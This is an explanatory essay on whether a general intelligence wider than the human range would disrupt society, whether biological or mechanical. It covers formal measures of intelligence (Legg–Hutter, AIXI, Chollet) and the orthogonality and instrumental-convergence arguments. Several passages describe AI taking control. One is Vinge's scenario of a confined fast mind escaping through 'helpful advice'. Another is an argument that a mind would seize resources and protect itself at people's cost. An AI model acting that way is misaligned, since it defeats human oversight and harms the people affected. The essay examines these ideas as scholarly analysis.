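# Would a general intelligence wider than the human range disrupt society whether it is biological or mechanical?

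## The claim and the four cases it compares

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated fields, rather than in a single one such as chess. Humans are the standard example. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the value of general intelligence, calls it a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps its owner acquire others, and cites the wide range of ecological niches humans occupy as the clearest sign of this. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked how the arrival of a second kind of general intelligence would affect human society, whether engineers built it from computer chips or biologists produced it by altering human brains.

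One possible answer is that a mind able to handle more kinds of information and pursue more kinds of goals than humans can would disrupt society, whatever its material. On this view, a mind much like ours would find a place in society even if it ran on a different material, roughly as a newcomer from another country does. No single author seems to have made the argument in exactly this form, but different writers supply its parts, and some accept one part while rejecting another.

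### Terms

The *substrate* of a mind is the material it runs on, such as living neurons or computer chips. An *information type* is a kind of input that a mind can take in and use, such as sight, text, sonar or raw genome sequence. The *human range* is the set of information types that humans can use, and goals that they can understand and pursue, without help from machines. If help from machines were allowed, raw genome sequence would fall within the human range, because a biologist can learn from a genome by using a computer that presents it to her as text and pictures.

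A *human-like mind* has a range and motives close to a human's, whatever it is made of. A *wider-than-human mind* is a general intelligence that uses more types of information and pursues more kinds of goals than humans can. Only the first definition includes motives. So if human-like minds settled into society peacefully and wider ones did not, the reason might be the difference in range, or it might be that the human-like minds had humanlike motives.

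*Integration* means that the new minds live and work under existing laws, markets and customs, which change only gradually. *Disruption* means change too large or too fast for existing institutions to absorb. At the extreme, humans lose control of their future. A technology that ruins one industry and enriches another falls well short of disruption in this sense.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks, and a *superintelligence* is an intelligence far above human ability in nearly all domains. Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much ability they require. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The paper excludes companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation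 with the scientific community. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, has a stricter definition. It requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

Both definitions measure a mind on human ground. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on AI and human enhancement, makes the point that "super" intelligence usually means more of the same intelligence that humans have. Range is a separate matter. A human mind running a thousand times faster might count as a superintelligence on some definitions and never leave the human range. A mind that read sonar and genomes as directly as people read faces, but reasoned at an ordinary level, would be wider than human without being superintelligent. (How to turn "wider" into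 mathematics is a further problem.)

Finally, a *brain emulation* is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as the brain's owner would. Bostrom described the procedure in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would extract a map of the neural connections from the images, and a large computer would run that map together with models of how each type of neuron works. This remains hypothetical for a human brain. Bostrom expected cruder attempts to come first and to yield "a distorted human-ish mind", which would be a poor test of claims about human-like minds.

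### Three claims and four minds

With these terms the argument separates into three claims:

- **Claim A:** a human-like mind on a new substrate would integrate.
- **Claim B:** a wider-than-human mind would disrupt.
- **Claim C:** the substrate makes no difference.

Crossing range with substrate gives four cases. "Mechanical" here includes electronic.

| | Biological substrate | Mechanical substrate |
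|---|---|---|
| **Human-like range** | An immigrant | A brain emulation |
| **Wider-than-human range** | A radically enhanced human | A machine superintelligence |

The immigrant is the familiar case. An adult arrives with skills, habits and a language from elsewhere, and the receiving society's courts, employers and schools more or less know what to do. The emulation has the same range as the person it copies but runs on chips. The comparison includes the machine superintelligence on the assumption that a system far more intelligent than people would also take in things they cannot, though the usual definitions do not guarantee this.

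The enhanced human is the hardest case to imagine, because better memory or quicker arithmetic would leave a person inside the human range. A proposal by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge comes closer to exceeding that range. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he suggested experiments on animal embryos that would give the brain a high-bandwidth connection to a computer while it was still forming. He thought this work might eventually produce animals with extra sense paths and "interesting intellectual abilities". A person who grew up with such a connection would have a new information type in living tissue.

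To assess claim B, we compare cases in the same column of the table, which differ in range but share a substrate. To assess claim C, we compare cases in the same row, which differ in substrate but share a range. Real cases rarely differ in only one way. An emulation would differ from an immigrant in its material, how fast it could run, and how many copies of it there could be.

### Two readings of "regardless"

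The claim that a wider mind would disrupt society whether it is biological or mechanical has two readings. The weak reading is that a biological mind, such as an enhanced human's, could cause disruption, and so could a machine. The strong reading is that the disruption would be equally large and equally fast in either case.

Much of the literature supports the weak reading and contradicts the strong one. Bostrom's work is an example. His 1998 definition leaves open how a superintelligence is implemented, and lists "cultured cortical tissue" and digital computers as possibilities. But in his 2014 article he wrote that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however much it is enhanced. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name, gives some of the reasons. An artificial neuron can operate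 a million times faster than a living one. Artificial minds are also easy to copy, and each copy starts with everything its predecessors knew, while a human child starts with almost no knowledge.

Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages of digital over biological intelligence: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, lossless copying, and the sharing of learned experience at high bandwidth. All six grow as computers improve, though analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital. The ability to move between computers, which they call "substrate independence", works against the strong reading, even though the name might suggest support for claim C. A program does not depend on any particular machine, so its owners can copy it, pause it and speed it up, which nobody can do with a brain.

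An emulation would share most of these advantages, so they also bear on claim A. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, suggests that being able to replicate people cheaply and perfectly, with their skills intact, would be "pretty transformative" even if nothing else changed. If that is right, an immigrant and an emulation with the same range would have very different effects, so claim A and the strong reading of claim C would both fail, but the weak reading of claim C would survive.

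### What would count against each claim

Claim A, on integration, would be false if emulations with ordinary human range and motives still overwhelmed labour markets or elections through their numbers or speed, or if people refused to live alongside them solely because of what they are made of.

A different kind of objection is that the case could never arise. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and language games, denies that intelligence is a detachable capacity that could pass from one substrate to another. It argues that human intelligence emerges from biological, embodied and social processes, and that a machine with comparable computing capacities would still lack a human's part in interpretation, social life and shared norms. This bears directly on integration, because integrating means taking part in norms. But the paper is about systems that compute statistically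 over learned representations. An emulation would remember a childhood and a circle of friends, so it is less obvious that the objection applies to it.

A wider-than-human mind that lived for decades under existing laws without straining them would count against Claim B, on disruption. A single such case would show that disruption isn't inevitable, but it could still be usual, so it makes sense to read the claim as one about the likely outcome. Evidence that upheaval depends on something other than range would be more damaging. For example, upheaval might disappear when the mind's motives change, or appear whenever a new population grows fast enough, however narrow its abilities.

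The evidence that would refute claim C depends on how the claim is read. The weak reading would fail if biology always held a wider mind back, because slow growth and a single body kept every enhanced person within reach of ordinary institutions. The strong reading would fail if a biological and a mechanical mind with the same range and motives showed a solid difference, in either direction, in the size or speed of the disruption they caused.

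The table also assumes that range and substrate can vary separately, and they may not. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that people can think far more than they can say or hear, so to communicate they had to form deep models of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange far more information might never need such models, or might form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give machines some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether it gives enough. If Lawrence is right, the cell for a human-like machine could stay empty unless someone copies a brain.

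### From Turing to Bostrom

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing defended the description of digital computers as brains. He argued that digital computers are universal, meaning that one with the right program can imitate any other calculating machine, so if a brain is a machine of that sort, a computer can imitate it. He conceded that the brain's behaviour would have to be predictable by calculation, and guessed that the computer would need to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day.

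*Can Digital Computers Think?* also contains an early version of the comparison between substrates. Turing said that a thinking machine might think better than we do, and that the possibility of the pig or the rat superseding us poses a "similar danger and humiliation". He thought people ignore the animals because they expect this to take several million years, whereas the machine, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Turing therefore accepted the weak reading of "regardless" but rejected the strong one on speed. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for the radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the talk's conclusion that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them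 to take control.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reprints his definition of this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's definition requires the machine to be better than people at what people do, but doesn't require it to do anything else.

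Vinge considered both biology and something close to range. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He then separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that even a thousand years of living that way would produce a single human insight. Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, and his view is probably the closest precursor of claim B.

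The same essay gives reasons to doubt the other two claims. Vinge argued that confinement would fail even against weak superhumanity. Someone locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly would, over what the prisoner experienced as years, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. The prisoner has an ordinary human range, so the escape depends only on speed. On substrate, one of Vinge's informal reviewers warned that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, and supposed that a creature made from scratch might be more benign. On this view, substrate matters because it affects motives, and the biological mind is more dangerous.

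Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, considered intelligent machines and enhanced brains together. He wrote that nature makes all humans roughly equal, while artificial systems generally come in a wide range of sizes. The best minds would then speak languages that ordinary humans could not learn, and the two groups might have different legal rights. Hibbard was less worried about machines escaping human control than about whom they would serve. If intelligence depends on how large a brain a person can afford, and wealth depends on intelligence, nobody could rise from one class to another. His argument fits the weak reading well, because brains that only some people can afford would divide society whether they were made of tissue or chips.

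Bostrom's 2014 book brought these routes together. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of its second chapter, lists five: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The book did not give them equal weight. In an article from the same year, Bostrom recommended enhancing human cognition first, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of machine intelligence. He expected this to bring the machines sooner, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science. On that view, enhanced humans would help bring about machine intelligence, and any disruption that followed would have both biological and mechanical origins.

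### Why the question is live in late 2026

Genewein and colleagues observe that many of the largest AI organisations now have human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade. They estimate the growth of "effective compute" by multiplying three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough in principle to run more copies of each of today's AI instances than there are people.

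A ten-year extrapolation of three trends deserves caution, and Genewein and colleagues say that each factor is uncertain. They also make a more modest calculation, which assumes that spending stops growing and machines become no more capable than they are now. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload about fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. They call the result "cognitive industrialization" and expect it to affect job markets, education and politics. This upheaval would come from AI being cheap and plentiful, even if its range of abilities never widened.

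They also allow for the opposite outcome, in which AGI is what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. A mechanical newcomer would then have integrated into society, which would be consistent with claim A if the newcomer were human-like.

Researchers disagree about whether an artificial general intelligence would be human-like. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a new intelligence that does not inherit "our muscles, our hormones, or our evolutionary priors" and exists for search and simulation over vast stores of learned material. Such a mind would probably not meet the definition of human-like motives, whatever its range. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, since current models already are. But being better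 than people at human tasks is little evidence that a system takes in kinds of information, or pursues kinds of goals, that people cannot.

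## Formal measures of generality beyond the human range

To compare human minds with wider ones, we need a scale that is not based on human abilities. IQ tests cannot provide one, because their designers leave out problems that nobody can solve. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered an alternative in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it as a formula.

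### The Legg–Hutter score

An *agent* here is anything that receives signals and responds with actions. At each turn the *environment* sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses an action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game where a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

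An agent's performance in one environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which that total can never exceed 1. To combine performance across environments they give each one a weight, and the weight depends on how simple the environment is. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short loop will print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of K halves the weight. The score of an agent π is then

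Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is the best one. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that produces the same four numbers and then 58. They want an agent that expects simple patterns to do better on average, and giving simple environments more weight achieves this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

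Legg and Hutter's framework can express both information types and the human range, though it uses neither term. Observations correspond to information types, and the rule that generates rewards corresponds to a goal. Two environments might send an agent the same sonar echoes but reward it for different things, such as finding fish or mapping the seabed. A mind's range is then, roughly, the set of environments in which it earns clearly more reward than an agent that acts at random.

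The formula leaves out some differences in both perception and motivation. Every observation is a symbol from a finite list, so sonar and text differ only in the patterns their symbols form, and nothing corresponds to having an ear or an eye. Goals come from outside, since every agent in the theory only tries to collect reward. The score therefore measures which goals an agent could serve if someone rewarded it for them, not which goals it would choose, so two agents with the same score could have very different motives.

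The measure does not depend on substrate. The definition places no limits on an agent's inner workings, and one of the agents that Legg and Hutter mention is a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. A biological and a mechanical mind with the same abilities are therefore equal by definition, which is not evidence that they would have equal effects on a society. The measure also excludes speed, because the agent and the environment take turns and the agent may think for as long as it likes before acting. Legg and Hutter defend the omission by pointing out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. A brain emulation that ran a thousand times faster than its original would get the same score as the original. This is useful for assessing claim B, that a wider mind would disrupt society, because the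 formula separates what a mind can do from its speed, numbers and motives.

The measure also gives generality a lot of weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would beat it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. They wrote that much of the brain exists to process signals from the human sense organs and "thus is quite specialised", and they wondered whether a person would score far above some machine learning algorithms. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

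### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg published the measure. AIXI starts with a list of every computable environment and treats each as a hypothesis about its world. It first gives each hypothesis a probability that depends on 2^(−K), so simple worlds start out more likely. After every observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. To choose an action, it calculates the rewards that would follow under each hypothesis, averages them by probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total. It needs no separate drive to explore, because an experiment likely to yield useful knowledge already has a high expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, since the list is infinite and K is uncomputable.

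Genewein, Legg, Hutter and colleagues treat AIXI as the far end of a continuum. Human-level AGI lies somewhere along it, superintelligence lies well beyond that, and computable systems can approach AIXI from below as they gain computing power. The researchers infer from this theory and from the practical advantages of digital minds that machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near the human level. They also see a resemblance between AIXI and present methods, since training a very large model to predict the next item in a vast body of data produces a rough version of AIXI's predictor, to which engineers can add planning. They call these arguments incomplete. The known algorithms that provably approach AIXI by brute force need computing power that grows very rapidly with each equal step in intelligence.

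AIXI outperforms other agents only on average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents certainly do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge of that environment. A passenger would be much safer in a car driven by Google's software of the time than in one driven by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues agree that a specialised system may outperform AIXI on any fixed set of tests, and expect AIXI to overtake it only as the set broadens.

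The end of the scale lies far outside the human range. But Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by human tasks, so a superintelligence's goals may still fall within that range.

AIXI is also an odd model for a member of society. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world or represent a world that contains another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to allow agents to reason about others like themselves. The original scale does include cooperative tasks, provided that a computer could simulate the partners. But integration means dealing with equals over a long period, and AIXI, the most intelligent agent on the scale, cannot represent them.

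### A wider agent that scores lower

Suppose there are only three environments. An agent with a human range does well in two and scores zero in the third. A wider agent does well in all three, but slightly worse than the human-range agent in the simplest.

| Environment | K | Weight, 2^(−K) | Human-range agent | Wider agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Following written instructions | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
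| Navigating by sonar | 8 | 0.0039 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | | | **0.138** | **0.129** |

Each agent's score is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its weight. The human-range agent scores 0.1125 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.1375, and the wider agent scores lower, at 0.1 + 0.025 + 0.0035 = 0.1285. Sonar, an entire information type that the human-range agent lacks, adds only 0.0035 to the wider agent's score, while a small weakness with faces lowers it by 0.0125.

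However, K depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. A language with short built-in commands for echoes and distances, but no convenient way to describe a face, might give K values of 8 for faces, 5 for instructions and 2 for sonar. The human-range agent would then score 0.0035 + 0.025 + 0, or about 0.029. The wider agent would score 0.0031 + 0.025 + 0.225, or about 0.253, which is almost nine times as much even though neither agent has changed.

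The standard defence is that a programmer can always write an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in another, so switching languages lengthens a description by at most the length of the interpreter. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter in a description of a million bits, but they can matter a lot for weights, because each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. In the example, no K changes by more than six bits, but a six-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 64. Legg and Hutter conceded that a change of language can alter the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as everyone used simple languages.

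Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the problem can get. They take any policy a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a language in which one particular environment has a very short description. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that uses this language starts out almost certain that departing from the policy leads to what Leike and Hutter call "hell". As long as AIXI expects more than some small reward from the policy, it follows the policy and so never sees any evidence that hell does not exist.

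This AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured in an ordinary language, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum in the rigged one. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The rigged languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Accepting only languages that can run one another with short interpreters does not solve the problem. The rigged language can run the ordinary one with an interpreter of about ten bits when the threshold for obedience is a reward of one in a thousand. The interpreter in the opposite direction is longer, but somebody still has to choose the ordinary language as the standard for measuring it. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for the languages that others can most easily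 simulate, but his attempt failed because the probabilities it relied on never settle to a stable value.

The formula cannot establish that a wider mind is more intelligent than a human one independently of the language chosen. People will score highly in a language with short words for faces, tools and speech, and human judges will probably find such a language natural.

Leike and Hutter also prove that when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one's choice forever and punishes the other's forever, so every agent, however foolish, is the best in some environment. We therefore can't use this comparison to define a wider mind without weights, although a mind that met the standard would score higher in any language. The comparison can still work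 for a smaller set of environments. In the example, the wider agent would only need to match the other's 0.9 with faces.

These proofs depend on an agent being able to make mistakes it can't undo. Leike and Hutter mention a large class of environments in which an agent can always recover, and where a sufficiently patient AIXI-like learner eventually does as well as possible. "Wider than human" is therefore still a coherent idea, as long as whoever uses it states which environments count. For claim B, the relevant environments are presumably those that occur on Earth and affect other people, a much smaller set than Legg and Hutter had in mind.

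### Whether humans are already general

All this assumes that the human range has a limit. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and therefore about whether a mind could go beyond it.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that the limits of human generality are easy to find. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so a single task that some other agent can learn and no human can is enough to prove that humans are not general. He notes that narrow AI systems can already estimate a face from a voice recording, recover a password from the sound of typing, and predict a person's age, sex and smoking status from a retinal photograph. He writes that unaided people cannot do these tasks to any degree and are unlikely to learn. He adds that humans also lack some abilities of other animals, and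 quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested that there might be thoughts we cannot think, just as there are odours we cannot smell.

The examples are good evidence that some types of information lie beyond the human range and that machines can use them. But each machine is specialized, and a collection of specialized machines isn't yet a general intelligence. Yampolskiy also suggests that humans cannot learn a task if an average person would need more than 120 years to learn it. But a task that would take 200 years is out of reach because people are slow and die. An ordinary human mind on a faster substrate might therefore count as wider than human, and the test would no longer distinguish range from speed.

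Yampolskiy thinks a mind with a wider range than humans is possible and will arrive with the first true AGI, since he equates AGI with superintelligence and places humans below both. He expects such a mind to be very hard to control. But he also writes that an AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, and that superiority in "a few strategic domains" is sufficient. If so, the danger comes from outperforming people in those domains, and wide generality is only one way to do that.

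Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, reaches the same conclusion about humans from the wiring of the eye. In a 2019 interview that Yampolskiy quotes, he imagined a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles its million or so fibres into a fixed random order. The device loses no information, but the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring points of the image. LeCun was confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, though this is a prediction from a thought experiment. He compared the cortex to a convolutional network, an image-recognition program that looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Shuffling the pixels would handicap such a program in the same way, so the argument also applies to machines.

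LeCun has also made a counting argument about the optic nerve. If each of its million fibres is either on or off, the nerve can carry 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A visual task such as "is there a cat?" assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks of this kind. For comparison, if a brain has 10^14 connections and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, its wiring takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits to describe. All possible brains of this kind can then perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different tasks. This is a tiny fraction of the possible tasks, since the exponent has 16 digits and the exponent in the number of possible tasks has 301,030.

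The arithmetic is correct, but it proves less about humans than it seems to. A machine with a billion times as many bits as the brain would have an exponent of 25 digits, still far short of 301,030. By this count, every physical mind that anyone could build is extremely specialised, and to about the same degree. Nearly all of the missing tasks are also arbitrary lists of yes and no, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to perform one. The count supports the view that two minds can perform different small fractions of the possible tasks, but it does not show that a machine could perform all the tasks humans can.

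The argument became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun told the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that our apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He said humans are poor at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well at everything, while a general one, as Hassabis uses the word, has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program. He granted that any finite system must specialise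 to some extent, but thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

Chess is a poor example for either side of the question about range, because humans understand the board and the aim of the game, and a computer that beats them is better at something they can already do. The shuffled optic nerve is a better example, because a brain may be unable to use that kind of input however long it tries. Hassabis's reply works best for problems that a person can write in symbols and solve step by step. Given a printout of the shuffled signals and a few centuries, someone could perhaps deduce what was in front of the eye, but most people would not call that seeing.

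If Hassabis is right, a mind could be wider than a human one in practice, because it would use more information than a person can use in a lifetime. People could still, in principle, learn anything it contained. Genewein and colleagues, who work at his company, define superintelligence by human tasks, which fits this view fairly well.

LeCun and three colleagues developed his side into a proposal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They accept for the sake of argument that brains are approximately Turing machines, but consider this irrelevant because people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people "feel general" only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They recommend replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence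 (SAI), which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and also fill gaps where humans are incapable. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks.

Part of their case rests on the No Free Lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, all learning methods perform equally well, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could escape the theorem by holding many algorithms and choosing among them, but the theorem also applies to the procedure for choosing, which is itself an algorithm. A stronger reply is that real-world problems do not all have equal weight. François Chollet, an AI researcher whose 2019 paper Yampolskiy quotes at length, notes that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. A mind could therefore be much wider than ours within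 this universe and do worse only on problems that never arise in it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources, without relying on the theorem. A system that spreads finite energy over more tasks has less for each, and in biology the generalist is seldom the best adapted to any one habitat. If this holds for AI, the minds that go beyond the human range will probably be many systems that do so in particular directions, each adapting quickly within its own area, and a single mind wider than ours in every direction would be at a disadvantage against them. Claim B would then need restating, because it concerns a general intelligence.

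The word "important" adds a further complication. If people decide which tasks are important, an SAI would handle a wider range of information types than humans do, but its range of goals would be no wider. It might read a genome directly, for example, but in order to cure a disease. Such a system would meet only the information half of the definition of a wider-than-human mind, which seems less likely than the goals half to put it in conflict with anyone.

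The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of an edge to the human range more firmly than Hassabis does. He calls humans "universal explainers". Turing showed that one kind of machine can carry out any computation, and Deutsch thinks something similar is true of explanation. In his view, a creature that can invent, criticise and improve explanations can in time understand anything that can be understood, so there is no higher level for another mind to reach. Other minds may be faster or remember more, but he thinks humans can make up for both with better tools.

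Deutsch's position is the hardest one for claim B. If he is right, no mind has goals that people could never understand, and every alien or machine intelligence would be human-like in the respect that matters most to him. Any disruption would have to come from speed, memory, numbers or motives. Vinge's example of a dog that gains no human insight from a thousand years of fast thinking does not refute Deutsch, because a defender can say that dogs fall below the threshold for explanation and humans do not. But it is difficult to show that there is only one threshold and that we are past it. We know of no species above us that could tell us otherwise, and if Hamming's unthinkable thoughts existed, we could not detect them.

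Deutsch's thesis also concerns what people can understand with unlimited help, while the human range, as defined here, excludes help from machines, so the two are compatible. A physicist may understand how sonar works and still be unable to find her way across a dark room by listening. A mind that could do so would be wider than hers in the types of information it can use, even if she could eventually understand everything about the room.

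### Chollet's measure of learning

The Legg–Hutter score measures results regardless of how they were produced, a weakness that bears on all these positions. Leike and Hutter show that a program can score almost as well as AIXI by storing a table of what AIXI would do for the first so many turns and doing nothing clever after that. Their version of the score gives later rewards less and less weight, so the turns after the table ends contribute almost nothing. The table would be enormous, but the program would not have to learn anything.

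Chollet's rival measure is designed to give such a program no credit. His definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, makes intelligence a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated scope of tasks. It accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent, unless its designers had built in the rules. A person who learns a game in an afternoon does well on this measure, unlike a table that covers every position.

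The important part here is the scope, which somebody has to specify before measuring anything. Chollet orders scopes from narrow to broad. A system may cope with variations on a single task, surprises across a family of related tasks, or the whole range of tasks within human experience, which is the level he calls generality. Beyond that he allows, in theory, for "universality", which would cover any task that a system could practically tackle in our universe. In his view humans are far from universal, since they do badly at planning more than a few years ahead and cannot really handle four dimensions. On the travelling-salesman puzzle, they are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

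Goldfeder and colleagues object that a "generality" with human limits is a contradiction in terms. They may be right about the word, but Chollet's scheme separates two ways of surpassing people that the Legg–Hutter score adds together. He expects that engineers may build systems with greater power to generalise or a broader scope, and either would be beyond human intelligence. A machine with greater power to generalise might learn a human trade from a single demonstration, yet never leave the human range. One with a broader scope might navigate by sonar and read genomes, but take as long as a child to learn how.

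## Philosophical arguments about range, power and peaceful coexistence

A mind that could navigate by sonar and read genomes, but learned as slowly as a child, would not obviously threaten anyone. Whether a wide range leads to disruption also depends on what the mind wants and whether anyone can stop it. The best-known arguments about artificial intelligence concern those two questions. Together they support claim B, that a wider mind would disrupt society, in four steps:

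1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a wider-than-human mind may not care about people (the *orthogonality thesis*).
2. Whatever its final goal, resources and continued existence will usually help it succeed (the *instrumental convergence thesis*).
3. It will therefore try to gain resources and protect itself, even at great cost to people.
4. Its range makes it capable enough to succeed.

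None of the steps mentions a material, and only the fourth depends on the mind having a wide range.

### Intelligence and final goals

The first two steps come from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Because such skill can serve any purpose, he concluded that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

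A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and act on it. Alan Gewirth, for instance, argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or contradict itself. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a being could plan superbly without being able to grasp them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly.

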